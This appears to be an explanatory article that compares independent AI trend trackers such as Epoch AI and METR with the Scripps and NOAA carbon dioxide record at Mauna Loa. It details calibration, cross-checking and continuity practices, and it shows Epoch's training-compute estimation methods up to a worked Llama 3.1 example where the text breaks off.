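# Independent AI trend trackers compared with the programs that measure atmospheric carbon dioxide

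## The organizations, their records and what it means to trust them

An AI tracker is an organization outside the AI developers that regularly publishes data on AI trends, such as how much computation goes into training the largest models or how well new models score on tests. Four of the best known are Epoch AI, the Stanford AI Index, METR and Artificial Analysis. Officials, journalists and investors use their charts to judge how fast the technology is advancing, and few could make the measurements themselves.

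The carbon dioxide record is the series of atmospheric measurements that began in 1958 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) maintain it. Its graph, the Keeling Curve, is among the most familiar charts in environmental science, and people who want better measurement of AI have begun to cite it as a precedent.

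### The carbon dioxide record and its keepers

Charles David Keeling started the Scripps CO2 Program in 1956 and directed it until his death in 2005. His son Ralph Keeling runs it now. It is a research program within the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which is part of the University of California San Diego, and is not a separate legal entity. Measurements began in 1957 at La Jolla, on the California coast, and at the South Pole, then in 1958 at Mauna Loa. The program now has 11 active stations, which run roughly north to south through the Pacific basin from the Arctic to the Antarctic. An analyzer at Mauna Loa takes readings on site, while the other stations send flasks of air to the La Jolla laboratory. The program's main product is the Mauna Loa series, and Scripps publishes the daily values on a public website, *The Keeling Curve*.

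NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory is a US government laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. According to NOAA, it began in 1972 under the name Geophysical Monitoring for Climatic Change. It also has sites in Alaska, Hawaii, American Samoa and at the South Pole, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2025), which listed it among the laboratories that a proposed federal budget would eliminate. University of Colorado employees do part of the work. The laboratory's main product is the Global Greenhouse Gas Reference Network, in which NOAA combines readings from its observatories with others from ground stations, towers and aircraft. NOAA also runs the Mauna Loa Observatory, where Scripps takes measurements as a guest.

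The readings revealed a seasonal cycle and a long-term rise. In the Northern Hemisphere, the concentration peaks in late spring and is lowest in late summer or early fall, because plants take up carbon dioxide while they grow and release it when photosynthesis slows in winter. The seasonal swing is larger toward the Arctic and much weaker in the Southern Hemisphere, which has less land. Each year's average is also higher than the last. At Mauna Loa, the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million (ppm) in the late 1950s to more than 420 ppm, measured as the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. The Mauna Loa and South Pole series were the first to show how fast the gas was accumulating, as NOAA (2007) notes in a timeline of its carbon work.

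The seasonal cycle is a reason to believe the rise, because an instrument that detects the same swing of a few ppm every year is precise enough to detect an increase of more than a hundred. A precise instrument can still drift slowly, so both institutions calibrate against reference gases. Scripps also puts its land stations as far as it can from vegetation and fossil fuel burning, so that the samples represent the wider atmosphere and not a nearby road or forest.

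The length of the carbon dioxide record is another reason to trust it. Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that scientists depend on knowing what happened in the past as well as what is happening now, "so we have context". A single reading of 420 ppm would mean little without the earlier ones. Few institutions sustain measurements for this long. NOAA's *World leader in monitoring atmospheric climate forcing agents*, written when the Boulder laboratory had another name, describes it as the only NOAA laboratory whose primary mission is continuous atmospheric monitoring "over decades to centuries", and ranks the Mauna Loa series among the most important long-term geophysical records on earth. Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, called the laboratory the "gold standard" for analyzing and calibrating such measurements (Mongabay, 2025).

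These are tributes from insiders, and Spinrad and Ralph Keeling were both speaking while the budget proposal threatened the work. The way NOAA and Scripps share the work is better evidence that the record can be trusted. The US Weather Bureau funded Charles David Keeling's first measurements at Mauna Loa and the South Pole, and according to NOAA, both institutions continue the record today. Each uses its own instruments, so a mistake at one would show up as a disagreement with the other.

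### Four AI trackers

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models. They founded an organization after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In its annual review, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had 21 full-time staff and that in early 2025 it had left its host organization and become an independent US charity under section 501(c)(3). Its main product is a set of public databases covering AI models, chips and data centers. Since October 2025 it has also published the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on at least four tests into one score. The index draws on more than three dozen tests in all.

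The Stanford AI Index is an annual report produced by a small program within Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The program is not a separate legal entity. Its steering committee has members from universities and industry, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. The first edition came out in 2017 and the ninth in 2026. According to the *AI Index*, the program's task is to "track, collate, distill, and visualize" data, and much of the report does consist of figures that other organizations produced.

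METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that started in 2022 as the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in 2023. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR lists 32 technical and operations staff, plus leadership and policy teams. Its best-known product is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

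The youngest of the four, Artificial Analysis, is a company. According to Built In LA's *Artificial Analysis, Inc*, it was founded in 2023 and has 47 employees. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, came from consulting, and its backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Artificial Analysis has tested more than 500 models, along with the cloud services that run them, for customers who need to choose among them. Its main product for following trends is the Intelligence Index, which AI Engineer's *George Cameron* describes as a measure of general capability. Like Epoch's index, it combines many tests into one number.

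All four present themselves as independent or impartial, which is a statement of intent. Users have to look further to see how far each one lives up to it.

### The comparison as its proponents draw it

Jacob Steinhardt compared the AI trackers with the carbon dioxide record in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, an essay on the blog Bounded Regret. He teaches statistics and computer science at Berkeley. According to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he also founded and heads Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Clark (2026) summarized the essay and endorsed its general thesis in *Import AI 446* on February 23, 2026.

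Steinhardt claims that technology often influences policy by making something measurable or by making a desired practice cheap. Satellite images of methane leaks put pressure on the companies responsible because they show where the leaks come from. The chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance, made a legal standard for fuel efficiency possible by letting American regulators test it the same way every time. Monitoring of carbon dioxide and global temperature has a more general use, which is to let everyone see that warming is happening and how fast, so that they can plan. Steinhardt gives COVID-19 testing the same role in the pandemic, and METR's time horizons and Epoch's reporting the same role for AI. Of the AI measurement tools on his list, he marks these as the ones that already exist. He lists public measures of deceptive behavior in models and a reliable way of accounting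 for compute as work still to be done.

This comparison is more modest than it may seem. A rough figure can still help a ministry plan, but it isn't accurate enough to trigger a fine. Steinhardt groups the AI trackers with planning tools, although he also expects their numbers to help governments decide where to set legal thresholds, which is closer to enforcement.

He also concedes that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to measure because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, while it is less obvious what to measure for AI. Epoch AI used four capability metrics in one analysis of whether progress had sped up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Kaplan (2026) was still weighing the merits of another metric, how well a model predicts text before its later training.

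Steinhardt and Clark are both involved in AI measurement themselves. Steinhardt urges technically skilled readers to consider joining measurement organizations, and names Transluce, METR and Epoch among them. Clark has built measurement teams at Anthropic and also sits on the AI Index's steering committee. Their involvement doesn't make the analogy wrong, but the analogy only compares the roles that measurements play in public debate. Two measurements can have the same role even if one is produced by far better methods.

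### Scientific authority and official standing

People who call a figure "authoritative" may mean that it has scientific authority or that it has official standing. Scientific authority is the trust people place in a figure because others can check how it was made and have done so. Official standing is the formal role that a government or international body gives to a figure or its producer. NOAA's laboratory has both, because other groups can compare their measurements with its own and it maintains calibration scales for the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate.

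The Scripps record has scientific authority, although no government appointed the university group that produces it to keep the world's official carbon dioxide figure. The record's reputation rests on its published data and on NOAA's parallel record, for which another team measures the same quantity with its own instruments.

By contrast, legislators chose the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act rather than measuring it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. This threshold has legal consequences for companies, and it may be a sensible place for a rule to start. But no experiment found that danger begins there, and a second team could not independently derive the same number.

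Fame is easy to confuse with either kind of authority. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani called METR's time-horizon chart "hugely influential" in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and the reporter thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the world's stock markets. Yet Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the method itself, objecting that the tasks are contrived and that the people whose working times set the scale were a small, biased sample.

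METR deserves less criticism here than its fans do. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists published notes on the limits of time horizons and a correction to its modelling. By disclosing its errors, METR gives others the means to check its work. It also has some official standing as an adviser, through a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, but that does not give the chart official standing.

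### What a careful user checks

Someone who has to decide how much weight a trend figure deserves can ask five things about it.

1. How does the producer arrive at the number? A Mauna Loa value is an instrument reading. Epoch's training compute figures are estimates, and much of the AI Index is compilation. A time horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to two sets of results, human working times and model success rates. All of these look alike once they are dots on a chart, but they go wrong in different ways.

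2. Can someone else reproduce it, and has anyone? Publishing the data and method makes a check possible; a parallel record is a check that somebody carries out. Agreement between two AI trackers counts for less when they share sources. Bommasani told Epoch that his colleagues at the AI Index use its material extensively, so a match between those two may be one estimate printed twice.

3. Who pays? The name of the funder settles little, since the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports both the Mauna Loa measurements and METR. It is more useful to ask whether the funder gains from a particular result, and whether the series would survive the funder's departure.

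4. How far does the monitor stand from the party it measures? Anyone can sample the air without a polluter's consent. METR has relied on AI companies for access to models and for free use of them, and a developer, unlike the atmosphere, can prepare for a test whose contents it knows.

5. Who relies on the figure, and did they look into it first? Epoch can point to citations by the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. A citation of that sort is evidence that a competent reader found the number useful. It is weaker evidence that the number is right, because economists at a central bank will often take a compute estimate as they find it, and the next reader may then trust the figure because the central bank used it.

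## How carbon dioxide readings are calibrated, cross-checked and kept continuous

People measured carbon dioxide in the air before Charles David Keeling's work at Mauna Loa, but their results were nearly useless for detecting a long-term rise. It was hard to tell a change in the whole atmosphere from a change in the wind or a fault in the instrument, and most of the daily routine at Mauna Loa exists to distinguish between them.

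### Why the Scandinavian network failed

After a conference in Stockholm in 1954, educational institutions set up 15 measuring stations across Scandinavia. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), the readings varied by place and by day because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep upwind could shift them. One expert called it "almost hopeless" to estimate the atmosphere's carbon dioxide, or its slow change, from such measurements.

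The Scandinavian network used a simple, imprecise chemical method at poorly chosen sites. The samples varied so much that the method seemed good enough, and its imprecision made it harder to see that the sites were a problem. Keeling, then a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a more precise method. He adapted a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure, from a 1916 paper, and used another scientist's technique of freezing carbon dioxide out of the air with liquid nitrogen. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that when he took samples in the wilderness, far from forests and cities, he kept getting almost the same value, about 310 ppm. He needed both the precise method and the remote sites to find this constancy, because a cruder method would have blurred it and the air over farmland varies too much.

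Carbon dioxide levels in clean air turned out to hardly fluctuate, so a precise instrument could detect a rise within a few years. This made a continuous infrared analyzer worth buying, though most of Keeling's senior colleagues had thought it too expensive for measuring a gas that fluctuated so widely. The Scandinavians eventually fixed their technique, but their stations still stood in winds from farmland and ocean. Keeling later judged that without Mauna Loa the world might have waited many years for data as good.

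### From the air intake to the monthly mean

The Mauna Loa Observatory stands at about 3,400 meters, surrounded by miles of bare lava. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008; last updated in 2020) is a public account of NOAA's procedure there, detailed enough to follow a single reading.

Air enters at the top of a 38-meter tower, high enough that people working below don't contaminate it. The system alternates between two intake lines, so a leak in either one makes their readings differ. The air then passes through a cold trap, which freezes out the water vapor because it would dilute the other gases. Adding 3% water vapor to dry air containing 413 ppm of carbon dioxide would lower the reading to 400.6 ppm, even though the amount of carbon dioxide is unchanged. That false drop equals about six years of the real rise.

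NOAA used an infrared analyzer until April 2019. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes how it works. Infrared light shines through a small cell of air onto a detector, which converts the light it receives into a voltage. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the light, so less reaches the detector when there is more of the gas. The voltage alone doesn't give the concentration, because it depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the cell, which varies with pressure and temperature.

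NOAA converted the analyzer's voltage to ppm by interrupting the outside air every hour and sending three reference gases through the same cell for five minutes each. In one example, the cylinders held 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm. NOAA ignored readings from the first minutes after each switch, while the previous gas was still clearing from the tubes. It fitted a curve to the three known concentrations and their voltages, then used the curve to calculate the concentration in the outside air. Because NOAA fitted a new curve each hour, the analyzer had little time to drift between calibrations.

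The present instrument uses a laser. It measures how quickly light fades between mirrors, both at a wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs and at one that it doesn't. Once an hour NOAA runs a single reference cylinder and records the difference, d, between that gas and the outside air. About every two weeks it also compares five standards of known concentration with the same cylinder and fits the equation

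x = c0 + c1·d + c2·d²

where x is the concentration in ppm and the three constants come from the fit. Nobody needs to know what is in the reference cylinder, since only differences from it enter the calculation.

A wrong value for one of the standards would make every reading wrong. To check for this, NOAA measures "target" cylinders, whose contents it knows very accurately, as if they were unknown samples. A wrong result means the calibration is faulty. The targets alternate every 11 hours, so over the weeks each one is measured at different times of day and can reveal an error that occurs only in the afternoon.

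Many of the resulting hourly averages reflect local conditions in Hawaii rather than the wider atmosphere. During the day, the sun warms the mountain and air flows up from lower slopes, where plants have removed some of its carbon dioxide, so NOAA flags all hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. At night, the wind usually turns downslope and brings clean air from above, but sometimes it carries gas from the volcano's crater. Volcanic carbon dioxide makes the readings fluctuate, so NOAA flags any hour in which the short-term averages have a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm. It also flags an hour that differs from the one before by more than 0.25 ppm, unless the neighboring hours show that the air really changed. It then flags any isolated hours left between flagged ones.

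In 2014, a typical year, 38% of hours remained after all these exclusions. The upslope rule alone removed 31%, and another 10% had no valid air reading because of calibrations or faults such as a broken pump. NOAA averages the readings from the remaining hours into daily and monthly values.

The selection rules make it difficult for a laboratory to choose its own trend, even when it keeps fewer than four hours in ten. They test steadiness and time of day, so a steady night at 440 ppm would pass as easily as one at 420. One Scripps rule does use the CO2 level. According to Monroe's *How are CO2 Data Processed*, Scripps drops otherwise steady afternoon periods if they are notably lower than other recent clean periods. Because the comparison is with recent values, the cutoff moves with the record. NOAA also leaves the rejected hours in its public files with flags, and Tans and Thoning advise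 users to change the selection where it doesn't suit them.

### The calibration chain

Calibrating an instrument with reference gases requires knowing how much carbon dioxide each cylinder contains. NOAA determines this with three ranks of standards.

| Standard | Purpose | How NOAA assigns its value |
|---|---|---|
| Working cylinders (tertiary standards) | Calibrate analyzers at NOAA's stations and in other laboratories | By comparison with secondary standards |
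| Secondary standards, which last three to five years | Spare the primary standards from wear | By comparison with primary standards |
| 19 primary standards, from about 250 to 800 ppm | Define the scale | By manometer, every two to three years |

A calibration scale is an agreed set of reference gases that makes readings from different instruments and years comparable. The set consists of the 19 primary cylinders. There is no higher rank of cylinder to check them against, so NOAA uses a manometer, as Keeling did. *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration* (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

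An operator fills a glass volume of about 6 liters with air from the cylinder and records its pressure and temperature. The air then flows over traps at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where the carbon dioxide freezes out. After removing the remaining water, the operator lets the carbon dioxide evaporate into a volume of only about 7 milliliters and again records pressure and temperature. The number of molecules in a gas is very nearly proportional to pressure times volume divided by temperature, so the fraction of carbon dioxide is

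x = (P₂V₂/T₂) ÷ (P₁V₁/T₁)

with 1 for the original air and 2 for the pure carbon dioxide. NOAA then corrects for the slight departure of real gases from this law and subtracts nitrous oxide, which freezes out together with the carbon dioxide. The tiny second volume makes the measurement practical. Squeezed into it, the carbon dioxide from a 400 ppm sample has roughly a third of the pressure of the original air.

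The calibration chain therefore ends in measurements of pressure, temperature and volume. Before a round of these measurements, NOAA typically sends its thermometers and pressure gauge to an accredited laboratory, whose staff can test them without knowing anything about the atmosphere.

NOAA also does this work for other countries. The World Meteorological Organization made it the central calibration laboratory for carbon dioxide in 1995, a role Scripps had held before. Laboratories around the world send cylinders to NOAA or buy them from it, which ties their readings to the same 19 cylinders. Without a common scale, according to NOAA's *Standard Reference Gases*, many global measurements would be useless for working out where carbon comes from and where it goes.

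The organization's target is for stations to agree within 0.1 ppm in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.05 ppm in the Southern. It is this strict because scientists infer sources and sinks from small differences between stations, and a calibration mismatch of a few tenths of a ppm could be mistaken for a forest absorbing carbon. Agreement between stations is easier to achieve than absolute accuracy. Hall and colleagues put the uncertainty of a value on the scale at 0.17 ppm when the concentration is 400 ppm, which is larger than the target. Stations can still meet the target because an error in the scale shifts all their readings in the same direction and cancels when one station's reading is subtracted from another's.

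The carbon dioxide concentration in the gas from a cylinder also tends to rise gradually as the pressure falls, so NOAA recalls its reference cylinders when about a fifth of the air is left and measures them again. If a cylinder has drifted, NOAA uses the stored instrument signals to recalculate the air readings that depended on it. Scripps labels the recent values on its website as preliminary until it has recalibrated its own reference gases.

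### What happened when the scale was wrong

In 2021 NOAA announced that its scale had been reading low, by about 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm, or 0.045%. Hall and colleagues traced the error to two causes. NOAA's software had looked up a property of carbon dioxide for a temperature 10 degrees too high, which made results about 0.03 ppm too low. The larger error arose because some of the purified gas soaked into the apparatus's rubber O-ring seals as the gas warmed in its small glass volume.

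The review also found more ordinary mistakes. Someone had entered one primary standard in the database as 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64. A secondary standard had drifted by 0.2 ppm in two years, and because no one had corrected for the drift, many values from 2008 and 2009 were too low.

NOAA applied the new scale to its old data as well as its new readings. Otherwise, anyone comparing the last old value with the first new one would have mistaken the change in scale, which was about a tenth as large as a typical year's rise, for a change in carbon dioxide. NOAA recovered and corrected 93% of the manometer records, gave the primary standards new values, used those to revise the secondary and working cylinders, and then recalculated its atmospheric data back to about 1979. AI trackers face the same problem whenever they change a method. If they don't recompute the old points, readers may mistake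 the effect of the new method for a real change in the trend.

For laboratories that can't reprocess everything, Hall and colleagues supply an approximate conversion:

new value = 1.00079 × old value − 0.142 ppm

The revised scale raises an old reading of 340 ppm by about 0.13 ppm and one of 400 ppm by about 0.17 ppm. A rise of 60 ppm on the old scale becomes 60.05 ppm on the new one, so the revision changed the readings more than the trend.

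In correcting for the O-rings, NOAA assumed that the gas escaped at a steady rate. Some of its own experiments suggested faster losses in the first minutes, which would make the correction about 0.2 ppm too small. NOAA therefore made a separate set of standards by weighing pure carbon dioxide into air that contained none. These agreed with the new scale to 0.03 ppm on average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also prepares its standards by weight, had found NOAA's old scale 0.19 ppm lower than its own, and on the new scale the average difference disappeared. Because weighing involves no O-rings and no freezing, the agreement is strong evidence that the correction is about right.

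Hall and colleagues concede that NOAA did not rigorously document its scales before 2007. NOAA has also left its data from before about 1980 on whatever Scripps scale was in use at the time, because the reference gases of that period were mixtures in nitrogen and needed large corrections. Changes are easier to follow now because NOAA's *Trends in CO2* carries a version date and a public change log.

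### Two laboratories on one mountain

Scripps and NOAA each publish an average for May, when carbon dioxide peaks each year. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives the latest average from each. NOAA's 2025 value below is its 2026 value minus the reported rise.

| Laboratory | May 2025 (ppm) | May 2026 (ppm) | Rise (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps | 430.2 | 432.00 | 1.8 |
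| NOAA | 430.5 | 432.3 | 1.8 |

The laboratories report different carbon dioxide levels but agree on the increase. If Scripps always reads s ppm away from the truth, the rise it measures from 2025 to 2026 is (true 2026 level + s) − (true 2025 level + s), and s cancels out. Any constant error in NOAA's readings cancels in the same way.

The cancellation works only when both figures come from the same series. A journalist who subtracted Scripps's 2025 figure from NOAA's 2026 figure would report a rise of 2.1 ppm, which is a sixth too high. Subtracting NOAA's 2025 figure from Scripps's 2026 figure would give 1.5 ppm.

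It also depends on the offset staying constant, and the offset is only roughly constant. Tans and Thoning found that the two laboratories' monthly means differed by 0.07 ppm on average from 1974 to 2019. In an earlier comparison, which ran to 2004, the yearly differences had a standard deviation of 0.12 ppm. If those variations are independent from year to year, the two laboratories' figures for a single year's rise should typically differ by about 0.17 ppm. The exact match in 2026 was therefore partly luck. The expected disagreement over ten years is no bigger than over one, so it hardly matters against a ten-year rise of around 20 ppm.

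This year's gap of 0.3 ppm between NOAA and Scripps is larger than the long-run average. NOAA's new scale, which raised its values by about 0.2 ppm at current concentrations, probably explains part of it. The laboratories also select different hours of data. Scripps accepts only runs of at least five consecutive hours in which the readings within each hour have a standard deviation below 0.15 ppm and the hourly averages agree to within 0.22 ppm.

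How much the agreement proves depends on how separate the two measurements are. The laboratories run separate analyzers, choose their hours by different rules and take their own flask samples, and Scripps has always kept its own manometric scale. But both sample the same mountain, and a NOAA scientist there, Aidan Colton, said that NOAA maintained Scripps's analyzer as well as its own, as WUKY (2013) reported. More important, from about 1980 until 1995 NOAA's calibrations depended partly or wholly on standards that Scripps had measured, so an error in the Scripps scale during those years could have passed into both records without causing any disagreement.

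The two scales diverged after 1995, and for some years nobody reconciled them. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, describes a joint project to put the two laboratories' data on a single scale. A shared scale would make the data easier to combine, but it would also make the two records a weaker check on each other.

The comparison can also miss small errors. Tans and Thoning consider the measurements accurate to about 0.2 ppm, and the 0.18 ppm error in NOAA's scale is within that margin. NOAA found the error by reviewing its own software and apparatus. The parallel record guards against larger failures, such as a contaminated intake or a badly drifting cylinder.

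NOAA also tests for faults in the tubing and drying. Each week its staff fill one pair of glass flasks from the analyzer's intake line and another pair with a battery-powered pump on the lava. The laboratory in Boulder analyzes both pairs. On average, the first pair differs from the analyzer by 0.08 ppm and the second by 0.12 ppm.

### How two programs came to run side by side

Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurements at the new Mauna Loa station. Keeling could have joined him in Washington but went to Scripps, where Roger Revelle wanted to start a carbon dioxide program, and stayed in touch with Wexler. This led to a university project in a government observatory, which nobody had planned. In 1974 NOAA, the Weather Bureau's successor, began its own global monitoring program and put a second analyzer on the mountain.

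Officials could now ask why the government should support two programs. According to the American Institute of Physics, program managers at the National Science Foundation told Keeling that they would not fund "routine monitoring" indefinitely. At one point they asked him to separate the routine work from the research so that another agency could take over the routine part, but he didn't reply. Through the 1970s and 1980s, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, staff at the foundation and NOAA worked together to move all responsibility for the measurements to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps program, which still had to accept odd conditions, including a "mandated convergence" with NOAA and a quota of two new discoveries a year.

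This history comes from the surviving program, and the case for a merger was stronger than that account suggests. NOAA had the larger network and a standing duty to monitor the atmosphere, while Keeling depended on grants he had to keep renewing. He answered that NOAA's program might one day have problems too, and that "at one spot on the Earth, two parallel sets of measurements were justified." His argument was more about keeping the measurements going than about making them accurate. The 2025 proposal to eliminate NOAA's laboratory has made it look prudent.

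Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record*, give another reason for keeping researchers close to the instruments. They describe Charles David Keeling's career as, in part, a campaign against systematic measurement error, and doubt that distinguishing research from routine measurement is much use in long-term monitoring. Keeling used the record to show, for example, that the northern growing season had lengthened. That finding depended on small shifts in the seasonal cycle over decades, so he had to find errors that would not have been visible on the famous graph.

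Scripps had the same concern when it changed equipment. Keeling's original analyzer ran from 1958 until 2006, and Scripps ran the replacement alongside it for a year before retiring the original. When a laser instrument arrived in December 2012, Scripps ran it in parallel with the older one and with NOAA's, and the three typically agreed within 0.2 to 0.3 ppm. Such an overlap shows directly how much the new instrument's readings differ from the old one's.

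### If the record had gaps

At first, Revelle favored large surveys of the air and ocean every decade or so, and one early aim of the program was a baseline that somebody could check again 10 or 20 years later. Scripps has used this as a thought experiment, asking what the Keeling Curve would look like with one measurement every decade or two.

The continuous carbon dioxide record largely avoids the doubts that would arise if readings came only from occasional surveys. Those surveys would still show a rise, but a skeptic could reasonably ask whether the later ones were as good as the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation, and a handful of points couldn't settle it. Comparing surveys from different months would also mix the seasonal swing into the trend. No old instrument would still be running when the new one arrived, so comparing their readings would depend on a few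 stored cylinders of reference gas and old notebooks.

Carbon dioxide measurements paused briefly in November 2022, when Mauna Loa erupted and lava buried more than a mile of the road to the observatory. Scripps and NOAA then began measuring at the summit of nearby Maunakea. In 2023, NOAA staff flew to Mauna Loa by helicopter, installed solar panels and batteries, and restarted measurements there. Workers finished a temporary road on March 26, 2026, but NOAA could not yet say when utility power would return.

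Joining the two sites' data is harder than replacing an analyzer, because reference gases can put the instruments on the same scale but can't correct for a real difference between the air on Maunakea and Mauna Loa. That difference can be estimated by measuring at both sites for a while. The eruption prevented this at the time of the move, so any overlap had to come after measurements at Mauna Loa resumed. UC San Diego's account of the interruption gives neither an offset between the summits nor an adjustment to the data. Anyone studying individual months from that winter should check which site the readings came from. The difference matters little for the trend since 1958, because there are long stretches of Mauna Loa data before and after the Maunakea readings.

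There are few ways to reconstruct a carbon dioxide reading that nobody took. Ice cores preserve old air in bubbles, and the reconstruction that Scripps uses reaches back about 400,000 years, with levels around 200 ppm in ice ages and 280 ppm in the warm periods between them. This record is enough to show that today's concentration is unusual, but it can't replace a missing month, because air keeps mixing through the compacting snow until the bubbles seal, so each sample blends the air of many years.

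A stored flask holds air from one place at a known moment, and a laboratory can analyze it long after an analyzer on the mountain has failed. But a NOAA flask captures only about 20 seconds of air, and somebody has to be there to fill it. NOAA could correct its readings back to 1979 because it had kept the original signals and calibration records. Such a correction cannot fill the gap in the graph from the spring of 1964, when Keeling's instrument failed amid budget cuts.

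## How Epoch AI estimates the computation behind AI models

Epoch AI works from documents, and a paper that gives a model's design and training data supports the same estimate sixty years later. Epoch could therefore still add an AI model from 1964 to its database, whereas nobody can go back and measure the air that Keeling's analyzer missed that year. Recent models are harder to estimate because the leading developers now disclose much less than they once did.

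Outsiders have no instrument that measures training compute, so Epoch estimates it with arithmetic simple enough for a reader to redo. The quality of an estimate therefore depends mostly on where the inputs came from.

### What the database contains

Epoch AI's founders first assembled the data for their 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which was still the organization's most cited in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). The paper used compute estimates for 98 notable models released since 2010, and by 2024 Epoch AI had 333 such estimates. In late November 2026 the database listed 3,731 models, 1,128 of them notable, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

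A model can enter the database if reliable documents show that it exists, it learns from data, and somebody actually trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* then defines a notable model as one that meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
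- the best performance of its time on a recognized test
- comparable historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch's staff

The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model, which excludes some smaller recent models and can steepen the trend line fitted to the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train, so a 1% threshold would be $4.9 million. The citation rule can have the same effect, because a small academic model from 2014 has had time to collect 5,000 citations and a small model from 2026 hasn't. In 2026 Epoch AI also planned to concentrate on leading developers and follow other models less closely. It avoids most of this problem by using only the largest models to calculate its headline growth rate.

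The main page of the database still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. Anyone who wants to reproduce Epoch's selection should therefore use the labels in the downloadable file rather than either written definition.

For each model, Epoch tries to record who made it, when it came out, how large it is and how its developer trained it. Many entries are incomplete:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share of 3,731 |
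|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilization of the chips | 63 | 2% |

Epoch also keeps free-text notes that explain where a value came from. The notes are often more useful than the value itself, because they let a reader see which numbers the developer published and which Epoch assumed.

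### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer reports training compute, Epoch copies the figure. Otherwise it uses one of two main methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out.

One method counts the arithmetic. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, usually words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. For a language model this gives

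training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts toward the total computation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only the number in use.

The formula is a shortcut, and it overestimates the computation in one of Epoch's own examples by about a third. Epoch added up the operations layer by layer for the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut would give 9.5 × 10^18. Most of the excess comes from parameters that serve as a lookup table for words and require almost no arithmetic. That table is a much smaller share of the parameters in a large modern model.

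The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second, according to its maker. Utilization is the fraction of that speed used to train the model. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers rarely publish their utilization, so Epoch usually takes a value from comparable models of the same period. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

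A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it is handling, which papers don't always report. The developers of a medical model called MedBERT trained it for a week on a single chip but didn't report the precision, so the estimate of its training computation could vary fourfold. In the FLOP count itself, Epoch AI gives a 16-bit operation the same weight as a 32-bit one.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

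Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and published unusually full details. It gave the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as about 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds. With 40% utilization, the hardware method gives

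(30.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

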